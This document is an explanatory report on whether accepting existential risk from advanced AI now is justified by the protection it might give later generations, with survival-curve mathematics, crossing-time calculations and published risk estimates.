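# Front-loaded AI risk and back-loaded protection across generations

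## The argument to be judged: accept AI risk now, gain protection later

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a permanent and drastic loss of its prospects. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems far more capable than people might cause one if their developers fail to make them safe. Safe systems might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid strikes. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore make what this report calls the netting argument, that developing advanced AI is acceptable if it removes more existential risk than it adds.

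The danger from advanced AI would come mostly around the time it arrives, before most of the protection. If it arrives in the coming decades, the danger would fall on people now living and their children, so the risk is front-loaded. The protection is back-loaded, because protection against asteroids, for example, is worth little in any one year but a great deal over ten thousand years, and most of the people it would help do not exist yet. Subtracting one risk from the other hides this difference in timing. Whether the difference should change the verdict depends partly on arithmetic and partly on ethics.

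### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. If it is feasible, he reasoned, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face that risk whatever it does today. But people may still influence the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. His example was advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well can help deal with nanotechnology. He concluded that overall risk therefore seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

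In that version, the risk from AI appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. This reasoning works only if AI is coming anyway and is about as dangerous early as late. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls this approach a "reordering" strategy and objects that an earlier arrival leaves less time to make AI safe, which could erase the gain or even raise total risk.

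Later versions use a distinction between state risks and step risks from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarizes the distinction and says Nick Beckstead had mentioned the idea in 2013. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not in general depend on how long the move takes. State risk is therefore always a reason to hurry, but step risk by itself is no reason to hurry or to wait. Delay helps if people use the time to make the step safer, but otherwise it only prolongs their exposure to state risks.

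The stakes look largest in the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of future generations. Over that time, even a slight yearly risk becomes a near-certainty if it never falls, so anything that lowers it protects an enormous number of people. This favours the netting argument. But Ord's estimates also pose a problem for the argument, because he attributes far more existential risk to human technology than to nature. According to the EA Forum entry, this implies that most of the risk lies in transitions and comparatively little in staying put. If so, humanity would be going through a dangerous transition to leave a fairly safe state.

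*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) opens by arguing that neither developing superintelligence nor forgoing it is safe. If people forgo it, 170,000 of them will keep dying every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity will remain exposed to an existential risk that Bostrom expects to grow as other technologies mature. If they develop it, they face new dangers from AI but may get rid of most of the old ones. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have bypass surgery, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette made by some critics of AI. The surgery carries a large risk on one day but may give the patient many good years, while refusing it leaves a small daily risk that accumulates.

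The comparison with heart surgery captures how the risk comes first and the benefit later, but the patient who might die on the operating table is the same person who would enjoy the extra years. With AI, a woman of seventy would share in the danger, while people in the 2300s would get much of the protection. Bostrom avoids this difficulty in this paper by adopting a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to particular people, here those already alive, and by supposing that superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives. He leaves the impersonal view, on which possible future lives also add value, for later work. His calculations therefore concern the life expectancy of individuals, while the netting argument concerns the survival of humanity, so someone could accept his conclusion about life expectancy and still reject the netting argument.

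*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses an economic model to show how much individual death differs from extinction. The model's population faces a constant risk of individual death and a separate constant risk of extinction. A purely selfish person treats the two alike, since either one ends her life. For a family line in which births exactly make up for deaths, only the extinction risk matters, because children can continue the line after a parent's death but not after extinction. So the 170,000 daily deaths, terrible as they are, do not belong in a sum of existential risks.

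### The terms and the premises

An existential catastrophe permanently ruins humanity's prospects, much as a farmer who loses the seed corn loses all future harvests, not just one year's. Humanity might survive such a catastrophe, but numerical examples are simplest if they count only extinction.

The risks resemble those facing a family on a flood plain, where each year there is a small chance that the river sweeps their house away. That chance is like background risk (r), a state risk defined as the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from other sources while advanced AI is absent. The family could move to a hill on the far bank, but they would have to cross the river once in a small boat. The chance that the boat sinks is like transition risk (p), a step risk defined as the one-off probability that the arrival of advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. No flood can reach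 them on the hill, but their new house might still burn down. This danger is like residual risk (r′), the yearly probability of existential catastrophe after a successful transition.

The survival curve shows the probability that humanity still exists at each future date. It is like a graph of how many of a café's hundred glasses are still unbroken each month, except that it shows a probability instead of a count because there is only one humanity. A generation is everyone born within the same twenty-five years or so. Generations overlap, so a single catastrophe could kill a grandmother, her daughter and her grandchild, who belong to three different generations.

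With these terms the netting argument runs as follows.

1. While advanced AI is absent, humanity runs the background risk r every year, and the danger accumulates.
2. Developing advanced AI brings a one-off transition risk p.
3. If the transition succeeds, the yearly risk falls to r′, well below r, and stays there.
4. Over the period that matters, the fall from r to r′ removes more existential risk than the transition adds.
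5. Developing advanced AI is acceptable if it lowers total existential risk.

Therefore, developing advanced AI is acceptable.

Premises 1 to 4 are about facts, however uncertain, and premise 5 is about ethics. Timing matters in both premise 4 and premise 5. Premise 4 depends heavily on how long "the period that matters" is. Suppose the transition to AI carries a 10% risk, and AI would entirely remove a background risk of 0.1% a year. That background risk adds up to about 5% over fifty years and about 18% over two hundred, so the same AI fails the test over the shorter period and passes it over the longer one. Premise 5 uses the word "total", so anyone who accepts it treats a percentage point of risk as the same no matter who bears it and in which century.

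The example's 10% AI risk is in line with Ord's estimate, reported by McAleese, of about a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Ord's estimate assumes that people make a serious effort to prevent one. It also allows for the possibility that advanced AI does not arrive in time to do harm, so the risk if it does arrive would be somewhat higher. The example's background risk of 0.1% a year is harder to defend. It compounds to about 9.5% over a century, close to the 8% or so that McAleese gets by combining Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics (1 in 30) and two groups of other man-made dangers (1 in 30 and 1 in 50). But he classes these as step risks from new technologies. For the dangers that accumulate each year, including nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and asteroids, his total is about 0.003% a year, roughly a thirtieth of the example's figure.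 He concludes that if those were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much loss.

A background risk of 0.1% a year is therefore a generous assumption for the netting argument, unless new technologies keep creating dangers at about the present rate. The risk will also change over time. Ord (2024) finds in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk from climate change is falling, while the risk of nuclear war has risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

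### What a single total leaves out

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people are in danger), its intensity (how badly each would suffer) and its probability. These three measures are enough to distinguish a stolen car from a nuclear war, but they leave out timing, so a danger next year and an equal danger in ninety years have the same magnitude.

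Suppose a government must choose between two plans. Each carries a 10% chance of human extinction over the next hundred years and none afterwards. Under plan A, all the risk falls in the first ten years, while under plan B it is the same every year, at a little over 0.1%.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction in years 1 to 10 | 10% | about 1% |
| Chance of extinction in years 11 to 100 | 0% | about 9% |
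| Chance that humanity exists in year 50 | 90% | about 95% |
| Chance that humanity exists in year 100 | 90% | 90% |

Someone who cares only whether humanity still exists in year 100 has no reason to prefer either plan. An eighty-year-old man with ten years to live has a strong reason to prefer plan B, because plan A is about ten times as dangerous for him. A girl who would be born in year 60 would face no danger after her birth under plan A, but under plan B she would face about a 4% chance that humanity dies out before the century ends. However, she is less likely to be born under plan A, which gives humanity a 90% chance of lasting until her birth, compared with about 94% under plan B. Whether plan A is better or worse for her depends on whether never existing counts as a loss to her, a question that calculating probabilities can't settle.

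### Whether anyone transfers risk to anyone

Plan A looks like plan B with the danger moved from later people to earlier ones. A change that lowers risk for one group of people by raising it for another is a risk transfer. Advanced AI may also be a risk transfer, in which the living take on danger so that their descendants can be safe, but this should not be assumed.

A levee transfers risk when it keeps one bank of a river dry by sending the flood over the other. The transition risk from AI is different because extinction would end the lives of the present generation and prevent every later one from existing. If AI killed everyone in 2040, nobody would be born in 2140. The people of 2140 have the risk safely behind them only if humanity survives it. People alive today also share in the protection, since a pandemic or a nuclear war in the next thirty years would kill them too. On this reading,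 later people face the early risk like everybody else and then receive more of the benefit.

One reply is that people who never come to exist suffer nothing, so perhaps only the living bear the early risk. This leads into the non-identity problem, the puzzle of whether a choice can wrong future people when it also determines who they will be. If the reply is right, "transfer" becomes a more natural word for the burden on the living. But if possible future lives count in their own right, later generations have the most to lose from a failed transition.

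### The questions in order

A judge of the netting argument needs answers to seven questions, and the order matters because the later answers use the earlier ones.

1. How much risk does each generation face with advanced AI, and how much without it? The single total has to come apart before anyone can compare the pieces.
2. When would the danger and the protection really arrive? A single moment of danger followed at once by safety is a simplification. AI might stay dangerous for decades, and its protection might take as long to build.
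3. Who gains and who loses? This is where the claim of a risk transfer stands or falls.
4. What do people alive today stand to gain for themselves? Cures and longer lives could repay them for some of the danger, or for more than all of it.
5. Should welfare count for less merely because it comes later? Even a small yearly discount shrinks benefits that lie centuries away, and those are most of what the netting argument has to offer.
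6. What may one generation fairly do to another? Present people might owe later ones protection, but they might also be entitled to refuse a gamble that mostly benefits others.
7. Would waiting lower the early risk? Premises 1 to 5 compare AI with no AI, and those may not be the only choices. If ten years of safety work would cut a 10% transition risk to 5%, at the price of ten more years of background risk at 0.1% a year, then developing AI now would be worse than developing it later, even if it were better than never developing it.

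## Working out each generation's risk with and without AI

Two survival curves on the same graph show how much risk each generation faces. One curve gives humanity's chance of surviving to each future year if it never develops advanced AI, and the other gives that chance if it develops advanced AI today. For a granddaughter, a reader can compare the two curves at the year she would turn eighty. The numbers in the running example illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

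### Drawing the two curves

Suppose that without AI the chance of extinction is 0.1% in any year. Humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving one year and a 99.9% × 99.9%, or about 99.8%, chance of surviving two. The philosopher David Thorstad calculates risk in the same way in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one period, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe across all periods. If the period risk is r and there are N periods, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N.

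The algebra is simpler if the danger acts continuously instead of once a year. The chance of surviving to year t without AI is then

S(t) = e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. The two versions differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point even after five hundred years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a more general form for their economic model of technology and survival, in which the danger, or hazard rate, can change over time. They plot the hazard rate on a graph, and the chance of survival is e raised to minus the area underneath. When the hazard rate stays at r, that area is a rectangle of height r and width t, which gives e^(−rt) again.

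With AI, humanity must first get through the transition, and the chance of that is 1 − p. It then lives with the residual risk r′. Multiplying the two chances gives

S(t) with AI = (1 − p) × e^(−r′t)

This formula assumes that the whole transition happens in year 0. Bostrom makes the same simplification. He grants that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of small advances, but he expects the main trade-offs to still apply in that case.

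For the family on the flood plain, the curve for staying put starts at 100% and slopes steadily down. The curve for moving drops at once by the chance that the boat sinks and then slopes more gently, or not at all. If the second slope is gentler, the curves must meet somewhere. The date at which they meet is the crossing time, after which survival is likelier with AI than without it. To find it, set the two formulas equal:

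e^(−rt) = (1 − p) × e^(−r′t)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives −rt = ln(1 − p) − r′t, and solving for t gives

crossing time = −ln(1 − p) / (r − r′)

The numerator is the transition risk converted to the same units as accumulated background risk, so a 10% transition risk becomes 0.105. The denominator is the yearly risk that AI removes. The crossing time is the number of years of protection needed to make up for the transition risk. If r′ is at least as large as r, no amount of time is enough.

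### The running example

In the running example, p is 10%, r is 0.1% a year and r′ is zero. The crossing time is 0.105 divided by 0.001, or about 105 years.

| Years from now | Chance humanity survives without AI | Chance humanity survives with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 90% |
| 105 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 90% |
| 500 | 60.7% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90% |

Over the next forty years, AI more than doubles the risk of extinction, from 3.9% to 10%. Over five hundred years, it cuts the risk by about three-quarters, from 39% to 10%.

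The crossing time is sensitive to all three inputs.

| Transition risk (p) | Background risk a year (r) | Residual risk a year (r′) | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0 | about 105 years |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0 | about 20 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0 | about 690 years |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0 | about 1,050 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.02% | about 132 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.05% | about 210 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | never |

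If the transition risk is only 2%, many people alive today would live to see the curves cross. If instead the background risk is a tenth as large, the crossing takes ten times as long. This is a problem for the netting argument, because background risk is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten. McAleese gives a figure of about 0.003% a year for dangers that accumulate with time, which would put the crossing some 3,500 years away.

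### Expected years of survival

The crossing time concerns the chance that humanity exists on a particular date, not the expected years of human life before then, which are the area under the survival curve. Thorstad calculates this area century by century, multiplying the years of life in each century by the chance that humanity survives it and adding the results.

The same total risk of extinction removes more expected years from a century if it comes early, because an early catastrophe takes away more of the century than a late one. If a 10% risk falls at the very start, humanity has a 90% chance of existing throughout, so the expected number of years, which is the area under the survival curve, is 90. If the same 10% is spread evenly over the century, the chance of survival falls gradually from 100% to 90%, and the expected number of years is about 95. With a population of ten billion,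 those five extra years amount to about fifty billion years of individual life.

The same thing happens in the running example. When the curves cross after 105 years, the chance of survival is the same in both worlds, but the expected years of human existence up to that point are 100 without AI and about 95 with it. The expected years become equal around year 215, roughly twice the crossing time. The crossing time matters to someone who wants humanity to be around in the distant future, while the later date matters to someone who values each year of human life.

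Over an unlimited future, humanity's expected survival is much longer with AI. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years without AI. With AI and a residual risk of 0.02% a year, it can expect to last 4,500 years, even after allowing for the 10% chance of failing at the start. This comparison gives a year in the fourth millennium the same weight as next year, so a discount rate would shrink AI's advantage.

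### What the curves mean for people born at different times

Suppose everyone lives to exactly eighty unless humanity dies out first. The table covers people born in four different years of the running example, the first just before the transition.

| Year of birth | Humanity lasts until the birth: without AI / with AI | Humanity lasts until the eightieth birthday: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|
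| 0 | 100% / 100% | 92.3% / 90% |
| 25 | 97.5% / 90% | 90.0% / 90% |
| 50 | 95.1% / 90% | 87.8% / 90% |
| 150 | 86.1% / 90% | 79.5% / 90% |

AI slightly worsens a newborn's chances of reaching eighty. The harm is greater for a forty-year-old with forty years left, who faces a 10% risk instead of 3.9%, and greatest for the very old, as it was under plan A. (Better medicine might repay them in some other way, but the survival curves leave that out.)

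With AI, people due to be born after the transition but before the crossing are less likely to be born but safer once they are, like the girl under plan A. A girl born in year 50 would face no further extinction risk with AI, but a 7.7% risk over her eighty years without it. Her chance of being born and reaching eighty is higher with AI.

Someone born in year 25 turns eighty in year 105, when the curves cross, so people born after about year 25 are more likely to live a full life with AI than without it. Many of them would be the children of people alive today. With AI, people born after year 105 are both more likely to be born and safer once they are.

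### Common errors

Many errors come from mixing up units of time. A background risk of 8% per century recurs every century, so over two centuries it adds up to 15%, which is more than a one-time transition risk of 10%. Comparing the two properly requires converting the per-century risk R into a yearly rate with the formula −ln(1 − R)/100. For 8% this gives 0.083% a year, and the cumulative background risk reaches the 10% transition risk after about 126 years.

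The conversion is right only for a danger that recurs. McAleese's 8% is for step risks from new technologies. Suppose these technologies carry an 8% risk this century and none later, while the accumulating dangers continue at 0.003% a year. If AI removed both kinds of risk, the curves would cross after about 730 years instead of 126.

It is also easy to mistake an individual's yearly chance of dying from any cause for r. Bostrom uses that chance, set at 2.5%, in similar mathematics. Putting it in place of r would make the curves cross after about four years.

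Another error is to count the same hazard twice. Ord's estimate of total existential risk this century, which Thorstad gives as 16.6%, already includes Ord's 10% for AI. Someone who derives the background rate from the whole 16.6% and then adds a 10% transition risk has included AI risk even in the world without AI. This overstates the risk in that world and puts the crossing at only 58 years. Taking AI out leaves a background risk of about 7.3% for the century, which moves the crossing to about 138 years.

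Forecasts can also make the background risk look too small. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a pandemic killing everyone within a century at 5%, but only because they are sure AI will arrive after fifty years and end the danger. Their 5% then covers fifty years of exposure, so the yearly rate without AI is about 0.1%, twice the rate found by spreading the 5% over the whole century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar correction, adjusting forecasts of pandemic risk for the chance that transformative AI or extinction from another cause comes first. The adjustment assumes a constant yearly chance of such an interruption, which, according to the paper, is probably not what the forecasters believed.

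Treating the risks as independent is a subtler mistake, because one danger can make another worse. McAleese points out that a war between great powers could increase the risk from AI by intensifying technological competition, even if the war itself was not an existential catastrophe. Preventing such a war would then lower p as well as r, so changing one input while holding the other fixed would give the wrong answer. Assuming independence usually has little effect on the total when the risks are combined, however. Thorstad, for example, adds biological and non-biological risk together on the assumption that the two catastrophes never strike in the same century, and for small risks the answer is nearly the same as if they were independent.

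AI could also raise the background risk before it becomes advanced. Bostrom considers the possibility that systems just short of superintelligence spread bioweapons or provoke conflict between states. If they raised r from 0.1% to 0.15% a year, the crossing time would fall from 105 years to 70. The case for advanced AI would look stronger only because less advanced AI had made the world more dangerous. Someone asking whether to develop AI at all should therefore compare developing it with a world that also lacks these earlier systems. The higher figure applies only if those systems already exist and people cannot get rid of them.

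### Why the residual risk matters so much

Setting r′ to zero is the most consequential simplification in the running example. McAleese argues that something close to this holds by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would not be a source of risk and would be powerful enough to remove all other risks. But people might survive the transition with AI systems that don't meet this definition. If AI ended the danger from pandemics but left every other danger unchanged, r′ would equal the sum of the remaining risks.

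Even a small residual risk makes survival unlikely if it lasts long enough. At 0.02% a year, the chance of survival with AI falls from 90% just after the transition to 81% after five hundred years and 12% after ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity can avoid catastrophe indefinitely only if the area under the hazard curve is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, its risk per century would have to be no more than about two in a million.

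He also doubts that people today can do much about risks a thousand centuries away. The netting argument depends on their being able to, because the protection has to last. Suppose AI removed all background risk for a hundred years, and the risk then returned to 0.1% a year. The two curves would never cross, because a hundred years of complete safety does not quite make up for a 10% chance of extinction at the start. If the protection lasted 150 years, the AI curve would overtake the other and stay ahead.

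The residual risk might also grow. One model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the pessimistic assumption that AI does nothing to reduce existential risk, and its extinction hazard rises as AI makes the economy larger. The hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth adds the same amount to it every year. In another version the hazard levels off at a ceiling, and the AI curve would end up ahead if that ceiling were below r and behind if it were above r.

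Suppose that in the running example the residual risk starts at zero and rises steadily without limit, reaching 0.1% a year after five hundred years. The curves cross after about 120 years, when AI's protection has made up for the risk of the transition, and cross back after about 880 years, when the rising residual risk has cancelled the gain. For the roughly 760 years in between, humanity is more likely to exist with AI than without it. But its expected future is shorter with AI, at about 800 years compared with 1,000 years without.

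## Checking when the danger and the protection arrive

The running example puts all of AI's danger in year 0 and gives every later year without AI the same 0.1% risk of extinction. It would hardly matter if the transition took twenty years instead of a day, since the curves would still cross after about 105 years. But if AI removed only natural dangers such as asteroids, the curves would not cross for well over a thousand years.

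Protection is back-loaded even if it begins at once, because a risk of 0.1% a year takes a long time to add up. For thirty years of protection to make up for a 10% transition risk, AI would have to remove a danger of about 0.35% a year, three and a half times the figure in the example.

### How long the transition would last

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a transition that is short but not instantaneous. Its numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimates that at full speed eighteen months would pass between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Spreading the running example's 10% evenly over those months gives a monthly danger about seventy times the background danger, so the danger is front-loaded in this model.

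The size of the danger is much less certain. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, at 75% during a full-speed transition. That number is a judgment, and nobody has measured a comparable risk. If p is 75%, the crossing time would be about 1,390 years.

AI researchers as a group are less pessimistic. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian minister Andrew Leigh describes a survey of 2,778 of them, published by Grace and colleagues in 2025. Depending on the wording of the question, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. But between 41% and 51% of respondents gave more than 10%. A transition risk of 5% would bring the crossing forward to about 51 years.

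Gan also divides the danger from AI itself into state risk and step risk. Training a stronger model with unknown properties is a step risk. Keeping an existing model in use is a state risk, because the longer the model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. In the scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), half of the risk is state risk.

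The danger from operating AI systems doesn't stop by itself when the transition ends. Suppose half of the running example's 10% came from operating them for eighteen months. That is about 3.5% a year, and if it continued, this residual risk would be thirty-five times as large as the background risk AI was supposed to remove. At the rate of progress in Gan's scenario, cutting it enough just to break even would take about fifteen months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety research, but he stresses that nobody knows how productive such research is.

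### What the other dangers add up to

Most discussions of the other dangers start from the estimates Ord published in 2020. The EA Crux Project, a website that compiles such figures, lists several of them. The table converts each into a yearly rate and shows when the curves would cross if AI carried a 10% transition risk and removed only that danger. It assumes that the yearly rate would otherwise stay constant until the curves cross.

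| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century | Yearly rate | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% | about 310 years |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | about 10,500 years |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | about 10,500 years |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | about 105,000 years |

Removing every risk on Ord's full list except AI gives the 138 years found earlier. Nuclear war and climate change could be terrible, but they contribute very little to that total. One reason is that extinction is hard to cause. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

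Ord warned readers not to treat these numbers as precise. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. The crossing time is so sensitive to the background risk that, even if his estimates are that accurate, we can't use them to determine whether AI's protection will take one century or ten to outweigh its danger.

The figures are also getting old. In his 2024 update, Ord found that COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also spurred vaccine development. Yet Leigh, speaking in 2026, still used the 2020 figure of around 3% for engineered pandemics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's yearly hazard at about 0.1%, the same as in the running example. They chose it to match a widely cited 2007 figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, so the agreement is not independent evidence that 0.1% is right.

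The evidence on natural dangers is much better, because humanity has a long record of surviving them. Ord explained the reasoning in the AlterNet interview *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving them all would have been about two in a billion.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this kind of reasoning to set limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they conclude that the risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, which makes a higher rate unlikely. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests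 a risk below 1 in 870,000. They also consider whether the record is biased because only survivors can study it, and judge that this probably doesn't affect the limits.

If AI removed only natural risk, it would take at least 1,475 years to offset a 10% transition risk, probably more than 9,000, and more than 90,000 if the tightest limit on natural risk is right. There are also other protections against natural risk. Leigh notes that astronomers and seismologists have already reduced the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes by detecting them better.

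The netting argument therefore depends on human-made dangers, for which no such record exists. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without synthetic biology is weak evidence that it would survive two hundred years with it.

### Why faster progress can be safer in the long run

A yearly risk that comes from technology should change as technology does. In the simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard in a given year depends only on how advanced technology is. The hazard at each level of technology is the net effect of the dangerous abilities it brings, such as engineering pathogens, and the protective ones, such as detecting new diseases and making vaccines.

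Humanity passes through each level once. The danger it meets there is the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years it stays, and the number of years is one divided by the speed of progress. Adding up all the levels gives the cumulative risk:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA

Here A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level. The chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X). If X is finite, doubling the speed at every level halves X.

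Suppose technology takes fifty years to pass through a mild stage, with a hazard of 0.05% a year, and another fifty to pass through a dangerous stage, with a hazard of 0.2% a year. After that it is perfectly safe. The table compares this history with one in which everything happens twice as fast.

| Years from now | Chance of survival at normal speed | Chance of survival at double speed |
|---|---|---|
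| 25 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 97.5% | 93.9% |
| 69 | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 100 and later | 88.2% | 93.9% |

Between years 25 and 50, the faster world is in the dangerous stage while the slower one is still in the mild stage. Someone with fifty years left to live would face a 6.1% risk of extinction in the faster world, compared with 2.5% in the slower one. But the faster world leaves the dangerous stage sooner, and its total risk is about half as large. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark that concern for the short term can motivate slowing technology. Early and late generations have the same conflict here as in the running example, but it arises without any single risky step.

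Stopping completely is the worst choice in this version of the model, because humanity would face today's hazard every year until a catastrophe happened. Going back to an earlier state is no better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

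The model's second part lets people buy safety. They can give up some of the consumption that technology makes possible, for example by banning risky processes or paying for pandemic detection. If x is the share of possible consumption that they keep, the hazard is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

In the numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that became twice as rich and spent the whole gain on safety would keep its old standard of living and face half its old hazard.

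Richer people have more reason to give up consumption for safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose. Risk can therefore rise and then fall as societies grow richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the fall sooner. Expecting faster growth can even reduce risk before the growth happens, because a more valuable future is worth more protection today.

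How far the hazard falls depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is measured by a parameter γ. In the model, humanity has some chance of surviving for good only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set it at 1.5, in line with much of the economic evidence. At that value, the hazard climbs from 0.1% a year today to about 0.16% in roughly twenty-five years, then declines, eventually by only 0.4% a year. More than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak, and the chance of surviving all of it is about 65%. Suddenly jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

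### When speed adds danger of its own

These results concern state risk, but the danger in the netting argument is mainly step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this separately by making the hazard also depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time spent at each level. If ζ is 1, these effects cancel and speed doesn't change the total hazard. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total hazard. This could happen if running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence.

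Safety spending can change this result. Once people have started to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk in their model as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the numbers above. But this generous threshold depends on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments without costing more. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases fits this assumption, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They describe their treatment of such risks as far from thorough.

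Trammell and Aschenbrenner put more emphasis on a safest speed in the latest version of their paper, from December 2025. In the abstract of the 2024 working paper, they wrote that acceleration typically makes an eventual catastrophe less likely. In the new abstract, they write instead that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. According to a passage from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate may be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner had already called the effect of speed on step risks ambiguous in the 2024 version, so this seems to be mostly a change of emphasis.

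Rowing across a river is similar. Slow rowers spend longer in the current, but rowing too hard can tip the boat. Suppose that at today's speed of progress, lingering in dangerous states adds 8% to cumulative risk and the steps add 2%, with ζ equal to 2. Doubling the speed changes these to 4% and 4%, which lowers the total from 10% to 8%. Quadrupling it gives 2% and 8%, the same total as today, and halving it gives 16% and 1%, a total of 17%.

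None of this shows that a particular step with a 10% risk is worth taking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if all the danger came from steps, stopping before the next one would always be safest. Their argument for speed therefore supports the netting argument only to the extent that humanity is already in a dangerous state and AI offers a way out of it. People could also make the passage safer without changing its speed. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, raises the possibility of spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues as before. It also raises doubts about whether the case for speed holds if risk peaks high enough, as it might with AI.

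### Whether a time of perils has to end

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period it must survive to reach lasting safety. Thorstad objects that people usually assert this without much argument. Dangerous technologies have made the world riskier so far, and nothing guarantees that the trend will reverse.

Thorstad thought the best argument for a reversal was the Kuznets curve in an early draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, but he did not find it convincing. *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, explains that the draft linked existential risk to consumption, whereas new technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Reducing consumption would not remove people's knowledge of how to engineer a virus.

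Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model withstands this criticism. In it, technology itself raises the hazard, and risk can still fall if people spend enough on safety. The model shows how a time of perils could end, but it doesn't establish whether the current one will. It answers Thorstad's point about consumption only if β is larger than α, which means that a society can lower its risk by devoting all the gains from new technology to safety. If that isn't possible, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

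It also assumes that a planner chooses the best policy, given how much she values the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can go wrong without one. If safety rules and tools improve on a fixed timetable, and technology grows slowly enough for the yearly hazard to shrink quickly towards zero, humanity has a chance of surviving in the long term. If technology accelerates but the timetable stays the same, the hazard may fall so slowly that catastrophe becomes certain.

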